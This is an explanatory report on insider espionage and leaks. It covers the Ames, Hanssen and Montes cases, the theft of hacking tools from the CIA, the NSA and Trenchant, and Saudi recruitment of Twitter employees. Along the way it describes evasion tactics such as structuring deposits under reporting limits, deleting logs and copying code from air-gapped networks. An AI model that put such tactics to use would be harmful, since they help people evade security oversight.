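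Sandra Grimes, a CIA officer who had postponed her resignation to join the hunt, was building a daily log of Ames's life. She said in an interview with the National Security Archive that she entered the times he came and went, his cigarette breaks, his lunches, every credit card charge, and his reported contacts with Soviet and East European officials. One evening a colleague, Dan Payne, received records from one of Ames's banks and read them out while she typed.

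The log showed that Ames had reported a lunch with Chuvakhin on 17 May 1985, and bank records showed a $9,000 deposit the next day. Grimes found two more deposits that followed meetings, one of $5,000 and one of $8,500, according to the Daily Herald. All three were below $10,000, the level at which American banks had to report cash deposits to the government. Ames later admitted that the KGB had paid him $50,000 on 17 May and that he usually split such payments to stay under the limit.

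A single deposit made the day after a meeting proves little. The FBI identified more than 14 meetings between Ames and Chuvakhin from May 1985 to July 1986, so roughly one day in 30 followed a meeting, and an unrelated deposit could easily have fallen on such a day. The more deposits a person makes, the more likely this coincidence becomes. Three such deposits within a few months, in the year the sources began to disappear, are much harder to attribute to chance.

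The timing of the deposits also pointed to espionage rather than the other explanations that investigators had struggled to rule out, such as wealth in Rosario's family or Ames smuggling drugs or emeralds from Colombia. Those could explain why he had money, but not why it reached his account just after he had lunch with a Soviet diplomat. Grimes said it did not take a rocket scientist to "add one plus one plus one", but she knew that this was not enough for a conviction.

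By October 1992 the mole hunters had found about $1 million in wire transfers and more than $500,000 in cash that Ames's salary could not explain. Most of the transfers came from an account in Zurich. According to FBI testimony reported in the Los Angeles Times (1994), he had stopped relying on small cash deposits once he was in Rome because wire transfers did not trigger a report to the government.

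Much of the evidence against Ames was seven years old. The CIA's own files held his early reports on Chuvakhin, and the FBI's Washington office had records of many more meetings that he had never reported. The FBI asked for the missing reports two or three times in the 1980s, then stopped asking. CIA security staff could have asked the banks for records in 1990, but they later said they had not known that the law allowed it.

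The FBI opened a full investigation of Ames in 1993. Agents tapped his phone and found a torn note in his rubbish about a secret meeting. They also saw a chalk mark on a mailbox that he used to signal his Russian contacts. They never caught him meeting those contacts, but they arrested him on 21 February 1994 because he was due to travel to Moscow on CIA business. He received a life sentence.

Grimes considers the Ames case a success because CIA staff found a spy through analysis, which she says had never happened before. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found "gross negligence" and counted ten sources who were executed. Both judgments are fair. The analysis worked within months of the request for bank records, but nobody requested them until more than two years after the Treasury reported the suspicious transactions.

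### Hanssen, 1979 to 2001

Hanssen first approached Soviet intelligence in November 1979, eight months after the FBI moved him to counterintelligence work in New York. He delivered a package to an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, and revealed only that he worked for the FBI. The GRU paid him at least $21,000. In spring 1981 his wife found him reading a message from the GRU in their basement. Hanssen said he confessed to a priest, gave money to charity and stopped spying, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003).

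Hanssen started spying again in October 1985, this time for the KGB, under the name "Ramon Garcia". He and the KGB exchanged documents and cash by leaving packages at hidden places around Washington. His best protection was that the KGB did not know who he was, so a defector could not name him. Yurchenko's description of Howard had shown only weeks earlier how a defector could expose a spy. Hanssen later became less careful and passed on reports from FBI inspections, which showed that he worked for the bureau.

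In his first two months, Hanssen named two KGB officers who were working for the FBI, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. Ames had already named both in June. The Soviets executed them, and the FBI learned of their arrests in late 1986.

The FBI formed a team of six to find out how it had lost the two men. The team first tried to establish who had known about them, but could not, because the bureau kept such poor track of its files and so many people had seen material they did not need. The team therefore investigated nobody, and in September 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

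Two later studies also failed. One team worked through old allegations in date order, but it had covered only the 1950s and 1960s by late 1988 and abandoned the project the next summer. The other study examined more than 50 FBI operations that had gone wrong since 1986. Hanssen had betrayed most of the important ones, but the study suggested that a mole was more likely to be in the CIA than in the FBI.

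In August 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, Mark Wauck, who was an FBI agent in Chicago, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. Wauck reported this and other suspicious incidents to a supervisor. He and the supervisor remember the conversation very differently, but the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that Wauck had said enough to justify some inquiry. The supervisor dismissed his concerns, partly because no rule required him to pass them on and no office existed to collect them.

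Hanssen broke off contact in December 1991. He attributed this to guilt, but the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew that the FBI and CIA had begun a new mole hunt. In July 1993 he walked up to a GRU officer in a garage, said that he was an FBI agent who had spied under the name Ramon Garcia, and offered him a package. The officer refused it, and the Russians, who apparently thought the approach was an American trick, protested to the US government. The FBI investigated without success, while Hanssen followed the investigation on the bureau's computers.

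From 1995 Hanssen worked at the State Department as the FBI's liaison officer, with a light workload and no supervision. He had a terminal connected to the Automated Case Support system, which held the FBI's case files. He searched it thousands of times, looking for sensitive cases. He also looked for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages, so he would have known to stop if his name had come up.

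Those searches could also have exposed Hanssen. The system could record who had looked for what, but FBI staff did not review the records unless someone had already made an allegation. As with the logs of Manning's copying, the evidence existed but nobody read it. An innocent employee might search for his own name, but he would probably have no good reason to search repeatedly for the places where a Russian spy leaves packages.

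### The pursuit of Brian Kelley

Ames's spying did not explain everything the United States had lost. The Russians had learned, for example, that the FBI was investigating Felix Bloch, a State Department official whom it suspected of helping the KGB. From 1993 the FBI searched for another mole and decided early that he worked at the CIA. Its agents settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who had worked on the Bloch case. The Justice Department's public summary refers to Kelley only as a CIA suspect.

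The reviewers thought that Kelley was a reasonable suspect at the start, given what the FBI knew. A long investigation found no conclusive evidence against him, yet the agents became surer of his guilt. They read ambiguous behaviour as suspicious and believed that an objective, scientific process had produced his name. But the 1993 report from the joint mole hunt had listed about 40 CIA employees with access to the lost cases and had no equivalent list for the FBI. A search confined to the CIA could not find Hanssen, who worked for the FBI.

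Other people could have stopped the investigation. Several senior FBI managers seriously doubted that Kelley was the mole, but they deferred to the agents on the case. The CIA's mole hunters did not have an equal say. In a 70-page report to the Justice Department, the FBI treated Kelley as the most damaging spy since Ames and asked whether prosecutors could charge him. It left the doubts out of the report and did not tell the department about important weaknesses in the evidence.

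In August 1999 FBI agents accused Kelley of spying, and the CIA put him on leave. Agents also questioned his family and told them that he was a spy. He could not disprove the accusation, because the lack of evidence against him was consistent with both innocence and very careful spying. He did not return to work until after Hanssen's arrest, about a year and a half later. The FBI then cleared him, and he was never charged with a crime.

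Kelley suffered most, but others also came under suspicion. The CIA had removed the officer with the inheritance from sensitive work even after learning where the money came from. Another CIA inquiry in 1988 examined 90 employees in one office and produced ten suspects. The investigator complained that there were "so many problem personalities" that none stood out. Mole hunters look for people who drink, overspend or behave oddly, but most such people are not spies.

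The mistake also helped Hanssen. In spring 1999 he came across the investigation in the case system, where FBI staff had accidentally put many of its documents. He learned the suspect's real name within a day. He told reviewers that he wanted to save the man by warning the Russians, and that the case offered the excitement he craved. He was also deep in debt and had set himself a target of about $100,000. He contacted the Russians that July, and they paid him $50,000 in August.

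The FBI caught Hanssen by paying for information. In 1987 the FBI and CIA began approaching Soviet intelligence officers who might know what had happened to their sources, and they expected to pay heavily. The effort produced little for years, but in 2000 the FBI paid a former Russian intelligence officer for material from the KGB's file on its anonymous spy. The file did not name the spy, but it contained a recording of him on the telephone in 1986. FBI staff had expected to hear Kelley's voice but recognised Hanssen's.

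The FBI lured Hanssen back to headquarters with a senior post in computer security, so that agents could watch him more easily. They arrested him on 18 February 2001, after he left a package for the Russians. He was two months from retirement. He pleaded guilty that July and received a life sentence in 2002.

### Montes, 1985 to 2001

Montes was a paralegal at the Justice Department and a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University when Cuban intelligence recruited her. She told other students that she was angry about American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. One of them was secretly working for Cuba and took her to dinner with a Cuban official in New York in December 1984. She agreed at once to help. In March 1985 she travelled secretly to Cuba through Madrid and Prague, and that September she started work as an analyst at the DIA, the defence department's intelligence agency.

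Whether Cuba sent Montes to the Defense Intelligence Agency remains in dispute. During plea negotiations, her lawyer told prosecutors that the Cubans had steered her towards the agency and helped with her application, according to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). Montes always insisted that the choice was hers. One reason to doubt her denial is that it fits the way she liked to describe herself, as a comrade who worked with the Cubans and not for them.

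Montes decided early on never to take a classified document out of the building. She memorised what she read, then wrote notes from memory or told her Cuban contacts in person. From about January 1986 until late 1998 she met them every two or three weeks, usually at weekends, in restaurants near Washington's underground stations. She believed that the DIA could trace what its staff did on their computers, so she looked up only subjects that her job covered and refused to go after anything else for the Cubans.

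Montes left security staff almost nothing to find. Her job gave her a legitimate reason to read the material, and she did not copy it or receive large sums of money that she would have had to explain. The Cubans also did not need her to look outside her own work, which covered Nicaragua and then, from February 1993, Cuba.

Montes was also very good at her job. Managers praised her repeatedly, and George Tenet, then deputy director of central intelligence, gave her a national award. Many colleagues knew she disapproved of American policy in Latin America, but none thought her views extreme enough to worry about. They had some reason to think so, since plenty of loyal officials disagree with their government. When a background investigator asked about her loyalty in 1986, she replied that she had a constitutional right to criticise policy. She was much more guarded about her opinions after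 that.

Like Hanssen, Montes found out what her employer had on record about her, but she did it legally. In March 1992 she asked for her DIA security file under the Privacy Act, which lets people request government records about themselves. The agency released all the investigative material in it. She said her reasons were personal, but she photographed the reports and gave them to the Cubans.

The CIA's losses in 1985 suggested that it had a mole, but no sudden run of arrests suggested one at the DIA. Although American intelligence operations against Cuba had gone badly before 1990, officials had another explanation, because a Cuban defector had revealed in 1987 that Havana had been running double agents against American agencies since 1978.

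In 1996 a colleague reported a concern about Montes. A DIA security officer interviewed Montes, and the agency kept a record of the report but found insufficient reason to go further. The colleague had only a feeling about her, with no document or payment that anyone could check. Given what happened to Kelley, it is hard to say that the agency should have pursued her on that alone.

That record became useful in 2000, when the security officer learned that the FBI was trying to identify an unknown official in Washington who was working for Cuba. He remembered Montes and took his suspicions to the bureau. FBI agents followed her and secretly searched her home. They had hoped to identify her Cuban contacts before arresting her, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 her work was about to give her access to American war plans, so they arrested her at her office on 21 September. She pleaded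 guilty in 2002, was sentenced to 25 years in prison and was released in January 2023.

The reviewers called the investigation efficient and effective once Montes had become a suspect. But a counterintelligence official in the defence department told them, "We only really catch the dumb spies," and said her capture had been luck.

### Motive, access and method

In each case, someone who knew the spy raised a concern years before the arrest: Ames's colleague more than four years before, Hanssen's brother-in-law more than ten, and Montes's colleague about five. They had noticed cash or an attitude, but connecting it to a stolen secret required records they could not see, such as bank statements, computer searches or the FBI's description of a Cuban spy.

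Managers made Ames and Hanssen harder to catch by leaving problems off the record. Ames never received an official reprimand in 31 years at the CIA, although he drank heavily, left a briefcase of secret papers on a subway train and was often late with his accounts. At the FBI, Hanssen broke into colleagues' computers, then reported it as a demonstration of weak security, and nobody questioned his explanation. Technicians later found that he had tried to install a password-cracking program, and he said he had only wanted to connect a colour printer. Neither incident went into his personnel or security file, so later reviewers could not see a pattern. Montes had no such history of problems.

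Money mattered more to Ames than to Hanssen. Ames reportedly received up to $2.5 million and wrote to the Russians asking for more. Hanssen took more than $600,000, but the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General gave more weight to his low self-esteem, his lifelong fascination with spying and his belief that he would get away with it. He kept much of the money in a savings account under his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. He told reviewers that having to disclose his finances would have deterred him more than any other security measure. Financial disclosure would have had no effect on Montes, who lived in a modest flat and said she would have refused payment.

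Ames, Hanssen and Montes could all reach the secrets that mattered most without a system administrator's rights. Ames and Hanssen had counterintelligence jobs that showed them which Soviet officials were working for the United States and how their colleagues hunted for spies. After his posting in Rome, Ames offered to set up a group to review all the CIA's Soviet cases for security problems. Montes knew less about mole hunts, but as a leading analyst on Cuba she saw what the United States knew about the country and could warn Havana of American plans.

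Ames, Hanssen and Montes differed most in how they got material out. Ames carried it out in shopping bags, and his KGB contacts were amazed that nobody stopped him. Hanssen walked out with originals of numbered Top Secret documents. Guards at the DIA checked bags at random, and Montes said this strengthened her decision to carry nothing out. The checks did not catch her, but they helped limit what Cuba received to what she could remember.

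## How were hacking tools taken from the CIA, the NSA and a contractor?

A stolen hacking tool is ready to use, whereas a foreign government still had to act on the knowledge that Ames, Hanssen and Montes passed on. Many hacking tools contain an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. The most valuable exploits use a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. Anyone who steals the code can use it against the same kinds of phones and computers, including those of the country that wrote it. The owner may not notice the theft, because copying the code leaves the original in place.

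Joshua Schulte took the CIA's hacking tools in 2016, and Peter Williams sold hacking tools from Trenchant, a defence contractor, between 2022 and 2025. The NSA also lost hacking tools, but nobody has publicly established how.

### The CIA's development network

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing files from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which hacks foreign targets, under the name "Vault 7". According to Fortune (2024), the files described how the CIA broke into Apple and Android phones and tried to turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices. A CIA task force sent its findings to the agency's director that October. The public has only a redacted excerpt, which Senator Ron Wyden obtained after it became evidence in court, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

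The tools were on DevLAN, the centre's software development network. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called day-to-day security there "woefully lax". Users shared administrator passwords, so a password did not reliably show who had used it. Nothing effective stopped people from plugging in removable media. Most of the sensitive tools were not kept in separate compartments, and users could open old data indefinitely, so one person could reach years of other people's work. The network had no user activity monitoring, and its servers kept no robust audit records. The centre had also failed to prepare ways to limit the damage if its tools got out.

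The task force estimated that a CIA employee stole between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016, equivalent to between 11.6 million and 2.2 billion pages of Microsoft Word. The range is so wide because nobody had recorded what left the network. The investigators admitted to making "educated assumptions" about the amount and the timing.

According to an emptywheel post that a reader quoted beneath *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* (Schneier, 2020), prosecutors at Schulte's first trial showed that he had tried to make sure one terabyte of data transferred properly. This suggests a figure within the range.

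The task force was more certain about what WikiLeaks held. It concluded that WikiLeaks had everything from Confluence, where the developers shared documents, and from Stash, where they stored source code. But it judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold folder", which contained the final versions of all the finished tools and their source code. WikiLeaks claimed to have published only a small part of its archive. The task force gave three reasons for doubting that the archive included the Gold folder:

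- The folder was better protected than the rest of the network.
- WikiLeaks had published code from Stash, although the Gold folder held newer versions that were easier to use.
- The folder ran to several terabytes, which made it harder to export.

The second reason is the weakest, because WikiLeaks might have been holding back the best material. The other two are more persuasive, but they apply to the same folder, so the case cannot show how much the folder's size alone contributed. The judgement also concerns only what WikiLeaks possessed, and the thief may have taken more. At Schulte's sentencing, prosecutors described the stolen files as the centre's entire tool development archives but did not say whether these included the Gold folder.

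The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, a year later according to the task force and ten and a half months later according to court records. If the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It thought the same was true of the vast majority of data on the CIA's "mission systems", the computers that its operational units ran for themselves. Because the tools were copied, nothing would have gone missing to alert the CIA, whereas the sources whom Ames betrayed had disappeared.

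### Schulte's dispute, theft and trials

Schulte wrote software for the centre from 2012 to 2016, and for a time he also helped administer a server that the developers used. In March 2016 managers moved him to another branch because of disputes with a fellow developer. He lost his rights over a project in the move, and in April he used his administrator powers to restore them. The centre's leaders then warned him and ordered that another division take over administrator rights from the developers, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*.

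The order came too late, because Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session on a server before he lost his rights. On 20 April, after other developers had left the office, he used that session to get into the backups and copy the archives. He then deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the stolen material to WikiLeaks from his home computer and wiped its drives on 5 May.

The CIA had a warning about Schulte before he stole anything, and acted on it. Managers addressed his future permissions but did not make sure that his existing access had been removed. They also had no monitoring that could show what an angry employee did next. More generally, the CIA task force found that medical, personnel and security staff and line managers had sometimes failed to combine what they knew about a possible insider threat.

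Schulte became a suspect soon after the loss became public. FBI agents interviewed him several times in March 2017, the month of the first release, and searched his New York flat. He denied everything and suggested other ways the files could have got out. Prosecutors said he had acted in revenge for the way the CIA treated him.

It took three trials to convict Schulte on all the charges. In March 2020 the first jury found him guilty of contempt of court and lying to the FBI, but several Espionage Act charges ended in a mistrial, Shadowproof reported. Schulte represented himself at the second trial and again denied being WikiLeaks' source, but the jury convicted him of the theft and the leak in July 2022. The judge, Jesse Furman, later threw out an obstruction charge but upheld the rest of the verdict, according to myMotherLode's *Former CIA employee's conviction confirmed after largest theft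 of top-secret information*. In September 2023 a third jury convicted him over images of child sexual abuse that agents had found on his computer.

Schulte's contempt conviction was for what he did in jail. He sent a protected court document to reporters in 2018, then used smuggled phones to email classified details of the CIA's development network to a journalist. By then he had no access to any CIA computer, but he still knew a great deal about the agency's work.

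On 1 February 2024 Furman sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison, most of it for the leak. Prosecutors had asked for life. The sentence was the longest to date for disclosing national defence information in a case other than traditional spying, according to RCFP's *A record sentence in the 'Vault 7' leak case*. Matthew Russell Lee reported in *In Josh Schulte Case Press Won Some CIPA Unsealing* that in July 2025 Furman refused to delay the forfeiture of Schulte's electronics during an appeal.

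Prosecutors said the leak had cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and put its staff and operations at risk. At trial, a former senior official called it a "digital Pearl Harbor". Furman told the court he had no doubt that the damage was massive, but that its full extent would probably never be known. The published files exposed methods that the CIA was using, and the agency never had a full record of what had been taken.

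### Martin and Pho at the NSA

Harold Martin took classified papers and digital files home from the late 1990s until the end of August 2016, when agents found them in his house and car. From 1993 to 2016 he worked for at least seven companies, which assigned him to various government agencies. He held clearances up to Top Secret, with access to compartmented information. The Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison* gives these dates from his plea agreement. His collection ran to as much as 50 terabytes, according to CyberScoop.

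Nextgov's *Ex-NSA Contractor to Serve 9 Years for Hoarding Classified Information* (2019) reported that Martin had once worked in Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit. His last employer was Booz Allen Hamilton, which had also employed Snowden. He kept taking material for three years after Snowden's leak, while the NSA was tightening its controls.

Martin pleaded guilty to one count of wilfully retaining national defence information and was sentenced to nine years in prison in July 2019. According to DW, the judge acknowledged there was no evidence he had intended to pass anything on. His crime was therefore neither a leak nor espionage. The government still had to treat much of the material as compromised, which prosecutors said can mean changing or abandoning whole programmes.

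Martin's hoard is a reason for caution about the Gold folder. Copying several terabytes in one evening may draw attention, but a person can carry out far more over 20 years.

Nghia Pho, a developer in Tailored Access Operations, did much the same over a shorter period. Between 2010 and March 2015 he took home Top Secret papers and files and kept them around his house in Maryland. He was sentenced to 66 months in prison. According to the Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison*, prosecutors said that he had made some intelligence capabilities unusable and forced the NSA to abandon important initiatives. They did not say that anyone else had obtained the files, but even without proof of that, the NSA could hardly keep relying on secret methods that had been in a private house for years.

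### Who supplied the Shadow Brokers?

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of hacking tools and offered to auction more. The tools very likely came from the NSA, and some shared names with programs in Snowden's documents, according to *Ghost hackers* (2026). The group wrote in comically broken English and asked for at least a million bitcoin. Fortune (2016) reported that it had received 69 bids by the end of October, worth about $1,400 in total. The auction was probably a ruse, because the group later gave many of the tools away.

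The most damaging release, on 14 April 2017, included EternalBlue and several other exploits, some of them for Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had fixed some of the Windows flaws the month before, according to *The Shadow Brokers* on Kris Yotam's wiki, but a fix protects only the computers it is installed on. Sophos (2017) reported that criminals and hostile states were using the stolen tools by November.

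The first common guess was that no insider was involved. Hackers could have found the tools on a staging server, a computer outside the NSA's own network from which it launched operations. In *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2017) recalled suspecting Russia at the time. He had reasoned that whoever stole the files in 2013 and kept them secret for three years must have wanted to send a signal, which he took to be a warning to the Obama administration not to punish Russia for hacking the Democratic Party.

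According to a summary by ThreatCluster, a former NSA employee thought an insider was more plausible, reasoning that the files were accessible only from within the agency. This is an informed opinion from someone who knew the NSA's systems, but it comes without evidence that outsiders can check.

Martin was an obvious suspect because he was arrested in the month the releases began. He cannot have been the publisher, because the Shadow Brokers kept posting while he was in custody, but he could still have been the source if somebody had stolen the files from him. In *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, Schneier (2017) considered this possible. Schneier also doubted that a foreign state would publish a mole's material while the mole was still in danger, because nobody would spy for that state again. He guessed that if there was a mole, the mole had been arrested before the first release. This argument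 assumes that a state was behind the releases and cared about future recruits, and neither is certain.

After 15 months, the FBI and the NSA's counterintelligence staff still could not tell whether the NSA had suffered a hack, an insider's leak or both, according to a *New York Times* report that Sophos summarised. They had arrested three employees since 2015 for taking classified files, and feared that others remained. The Justice Department did not connect Martin or Pho with the Shadow Brokers when it announced their sentences. Ten years after the first release, the group's identity is still unknown. The case was a loss for the NSA, but it is not evidence of what insiders do because no insider has been shown to be responsible.

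### Williams at Trenchant

Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris, finds flaws in software and sells tools for exploiting them to the US government and selected allies. Peter Williams, an Australian, had worked for his country's equivalent of the NSA before joining one of the firms that became Trenchant. In April 2022 he opened an anonymous email account as "John Taylor" and offered one of the company's tools to a Russian broker. The first contract was worth about $240,000 in cryptocurrency.

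Over the next three years Williams sold eight tools or components under written contracts worth more than $4 million in all, some of it for keeping the tools working after the sale. He received about $1.3 million. His legitimate pay over the same period was more than $2.25 million.

Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an "air-gapped" network, which protects against outside hackers because it has no connection to the internet. Williams copied code onto a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, then moved it to a personal computer and removed anything that identified him or Trenchant. The journalist Kim Zetter (2025), in *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer*, took this account from the statement of facts that prosecutors filed with his guilty plea. Williams also had "super user" access, which let him see all the activity, logs and data on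 the network.

In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams became general manager that month and oversaw the company's own leak inquiry. A trusted company investigator did the work, according to the court document. The inquiry found that nobody had compromised the secure network except a former employee, who had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. Trenchant gave the results to the FBI in November.

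Three months later Williams suspended a developer on a video call, and the company then fired the developer. Colleagues told him that Trenchant suspected him of stealing exploits for Google's Chrome browser. He denied it and said he had worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to Chrome exploits. TechCrunch reported in *U.S. government accuses former L3Harris cyber boss of stealing trade secrets* that three other former employees confirmed that Trenchant limited access by the type of device or software people worked on. Prosecutors later said that Williams had stood by while an employee was blamed for Williams's conduct.

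Williams kept selling while the FBI ran its own investigation. He signed a $500,000 contract in June 2025 and delivered the code days before agents interviewed him on 2 July. He told them that an insider might steal from the network by downloading material to a phone or an external drive. On 6 August, an hour into a second interview, the agents showed him copies of his contracts and receipts for his cryptocurrency payments. He confessed and said he had used the method he described in July, according to Zetter in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*.

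Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026. He had estimated Trenchant's loss at $35 million, and prosecutors sought that much in restitution. In May the court ordered him to pay $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million, according to Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer*.

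Whether Williams was spying for Russia depends on what he knew. His lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products rather than classified ones, that the broker also had private customers, and that there was no evidence Williams knew a government would get them. Prosecutors did not accuse him of economic espionage, which is consistent with this argument. But the broker openly advertised that it sold to the Russian government, so he must at least have known that the Russian government was likely to get the tools. He also made another sale after recognising his own code in the hands of a South Korean broker, so he knew by then that the tools were spreading.

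The court papers did not name the Russian buyer. On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Russian firm Operation Zero and said the firm had acquired eight tools stolen from an American company. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026) quotes the Treasury as saying that the firm had resold them to "at least one unauthorized user".

It is uncertain where the tools went after that. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Google and the security firm iVerify described Coruna, a kit for breaking into older iPhones that both foreign spies and criminals had used. Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) notes that two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of it. How Coruna leaked remains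 unclear, according to Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch*, so the leak can't be confidently attributed to Williams.

### Why did the CIA guard its tools less well than its office network?

The CIA had been an early leader in securing its "enterprise" network, the office system that staff across the agency used. By 2016 that system had safeguards, including user activity monitoring, that were missing from DevLAN, the network that held the agency's cyber weapons.

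Who ran the two networks explains much of this. For years the CIA's operational units had built their own systems, outside the control of the central computing staff, to get the particular functions they wanted quickly. The CIA task force called this "shadow IT" and accepted that such systems often served a valid purpose, but the units that owned them could decide how, or whether, to police themselves. No single officer had the power to make sure every system was secure, so nobody was accountable for those that weren't.

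The centre's DevLAN network had passed its official certification and met every CIA requirement in force at the time. Those requirements did not include monitoring user activity on mission systems, even though Manning and Snowden had already shown what an unmonitored user could take. The task force blamed the delay in introducing monitoring on spending choices and resistance from staff. It also found that frequent security reviews covered people with special rights on the office network but not developers such as Schulte, who had extraordinary access to the tools.

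Managers were under pressure to produce new tools, and the task force wrote that the centre put building them ahead of securing its own systems. A missing tool could delay an operation that week, while weak security did no visible harm until somebody exploited it. Developers also had good reasons to dislike controls, because they needed to share code and test unusual programs. Software that watches for suspicious behaviour would probably have raised many false alarms among people who wrote hacking tools. The monitoring therefore needed to be designed around their work, but the CIA had left DevLAN with almost none.

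Wyden pointed to a different cause. Congress had exempted intelligence agencies from the cybersecurity requirements that bind the rest of the federal government, expecting them to do better on their own, and he called this a mistake. The exemption may help explain why nobody outside the CIA forced it to act, but it cannot explain why the two networks differed, because both belonged to the CIA.

The comparison is also based only on the CIA. The public records on Martin and Pho contain little about how the NSA guarded its tools, and Trenchant kept its code on a separate network with no internet connection.

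The task force recommended that the CIA divide up its most dangerous tools, along with the people who knew about them, and strictly enforce the need-to-know rule. Trenchant already did something similar by limiting its developers to the platforms they worked on. But Williams, who was in charge of finding the thief, could see everything on the network.

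## How have governments used employees of online platforms?

Companies that run online platforms often know who their anonymous users are. A government that wants to find its critics can ask the company for their details, hack its computers or persuade an employee to look them up. In 2014 and 2015 an adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now crown prince of Saudi Arabia, cultivated two employees of Twitter, since renamed X. Both viewed the private details of an account that criticised the royal family.

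A jury convicted one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022. The other, Ali Alzabarah, flew to Saudi Arabia and has not stood trial. Most of what the public knows about him comes from an FBI agent's affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2019). The affidavit's claims about him are allegations, although prosecutors used some of the same evidence at Abouammo's trial.

### How Saudi officials approached Abouammo

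Twitter hired Abouammo in 2013 to work with influential users in the Middle East and North Africa. Half of its users in the region were in Saudi Arabia, according to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), so getting to know powerful Saudis was part of his job.

The first contacts were routine. In April 2014 a public relations firm working for the Saudi embassy asked Twitter to verify a news personality's account, which meant confirming that it was genuine. In May a business council asked Abouammo to arrange a tour of the San Francisco office for some Saudi entrepreneurs. Bader Binasaker, who ran Mohammed bin Salman's charitable foundation, came with them on 13 June and emailed Abouammo that day about verifying the prince's account.

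In November, Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi social media company that worked for the royal family, asked Abouammo for an "urgent meeting" and met him outside the office. On 5 December Abouammo, in London for a company conference, met Binasaker, who gave him a Hublot watch. Abouammo later tried to sell it for $42,000. Twitter required staff to report and return any gift worth more than $100. At the London meeting, the two men also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account with more than a million followers that accused the royal family of corruption.

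Abouammo looked up @mujtahidd's private details a week after the London meeting and on six more days over the next ten weeks. In January Binasaker emailed him a file accusing the account of breaking Saudi law. In February Binasaker wrote about a second account, which Twitter had suspended for impersonating a Saudi official, and Abouammo looked that one up too. The same month Binasaker sent $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name.

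Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015, but Binasaker sent him another $100,000 that July and a third $100,000 in January 2016. After the July payment, Abouammo asked him, "Need anything from Twitter?" Abouammo could no longer access user accounts himself, but he passed Saudi requests on to former colleagues.

The FBI never recovered the WhatsApp messages between the two men, and the trial judge, Edward Chen, found no direct evidence that Abouammo had handed over what he saw. Abouammo admitted to agents that Binasaker had urged him to open the account, but he denied passing anything on. He said the money was for consulting work after he left Twitter, which is hard to believe because the first payment arrived three months before he left.

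### What Alzabarah looked up

Alzabarah was a site reliability engineer, whose job was to keep the website running. Such engineers often have very wide access to a company's internal systems, according to BuzzFeed News' *How Saudi Arabia infiltrated Twitter*. He was a Saudi citizen who came to the United States in 2005 on a Saudi scholarship and had worked at Twitter since August 2013.

Abouammo told the FBI that he felt bad about introducing Alzabarah to Saudi officials. In February 2015 Almutairi called Alzabarah, got his CV and had dinner with him. On 14 May Alzabarah flew to Washington, where Binasaker was visiting with an official Saudi delegation. Alzabarah stayed less than 12 hours. He told his wife that the office of a member of the royal family had asked him to come.

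A week later, on 21 May, Alzabarah opened @mujtahidd's account. By 18 November he had looked up more than 6,000 users, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He accessed about 5,502 of them on 14 June alone, possibly by running bulk searches in Twitter's databases. On the other days he averaged about three accounts a day, for a total of a little over 500.

The evidence that data reached Binasaker is stronger for Alzabarah than for Abouammo. On 6 June Alzabarah looked up four users' accounts within half an hour. Less than five hours after the last lookup, Binasaker saved a note in his own email account about the same four people. It included one user's latest login, from that morning. Another user normally hid his location, but the note listed one login, 12 days earlier, when he had not, and included his IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

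The Saudi authorities also had an official way to get information. American law lets a company give user data to a government if it believes in good faith that somebody faces death or serious injury. Saudi Arabia had made emergency requests under this rule about at least 33 of the users whom Alzabarah looked up. On 29 May he accessed two accounts between calls with Binasaker. Saudi Arabia requested data on both later that day, and Twitter agreed to both requests. One had posted pictures of a home-made bomb, so the Saudis were not interested only in peaceful critics.

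Alzabarah could give the Saudis more than Twitter would have. A normal emergency response covered 48 hours of connection records, whereas he could see all of a user's recent IP addresses and a log of everything the user did on the site. He could also look up people the Saudis had not asked Twitter about. They had made no request about two of the four users in Binasaker's note, or about @mujtahidd while Alzabarah was watching that account.

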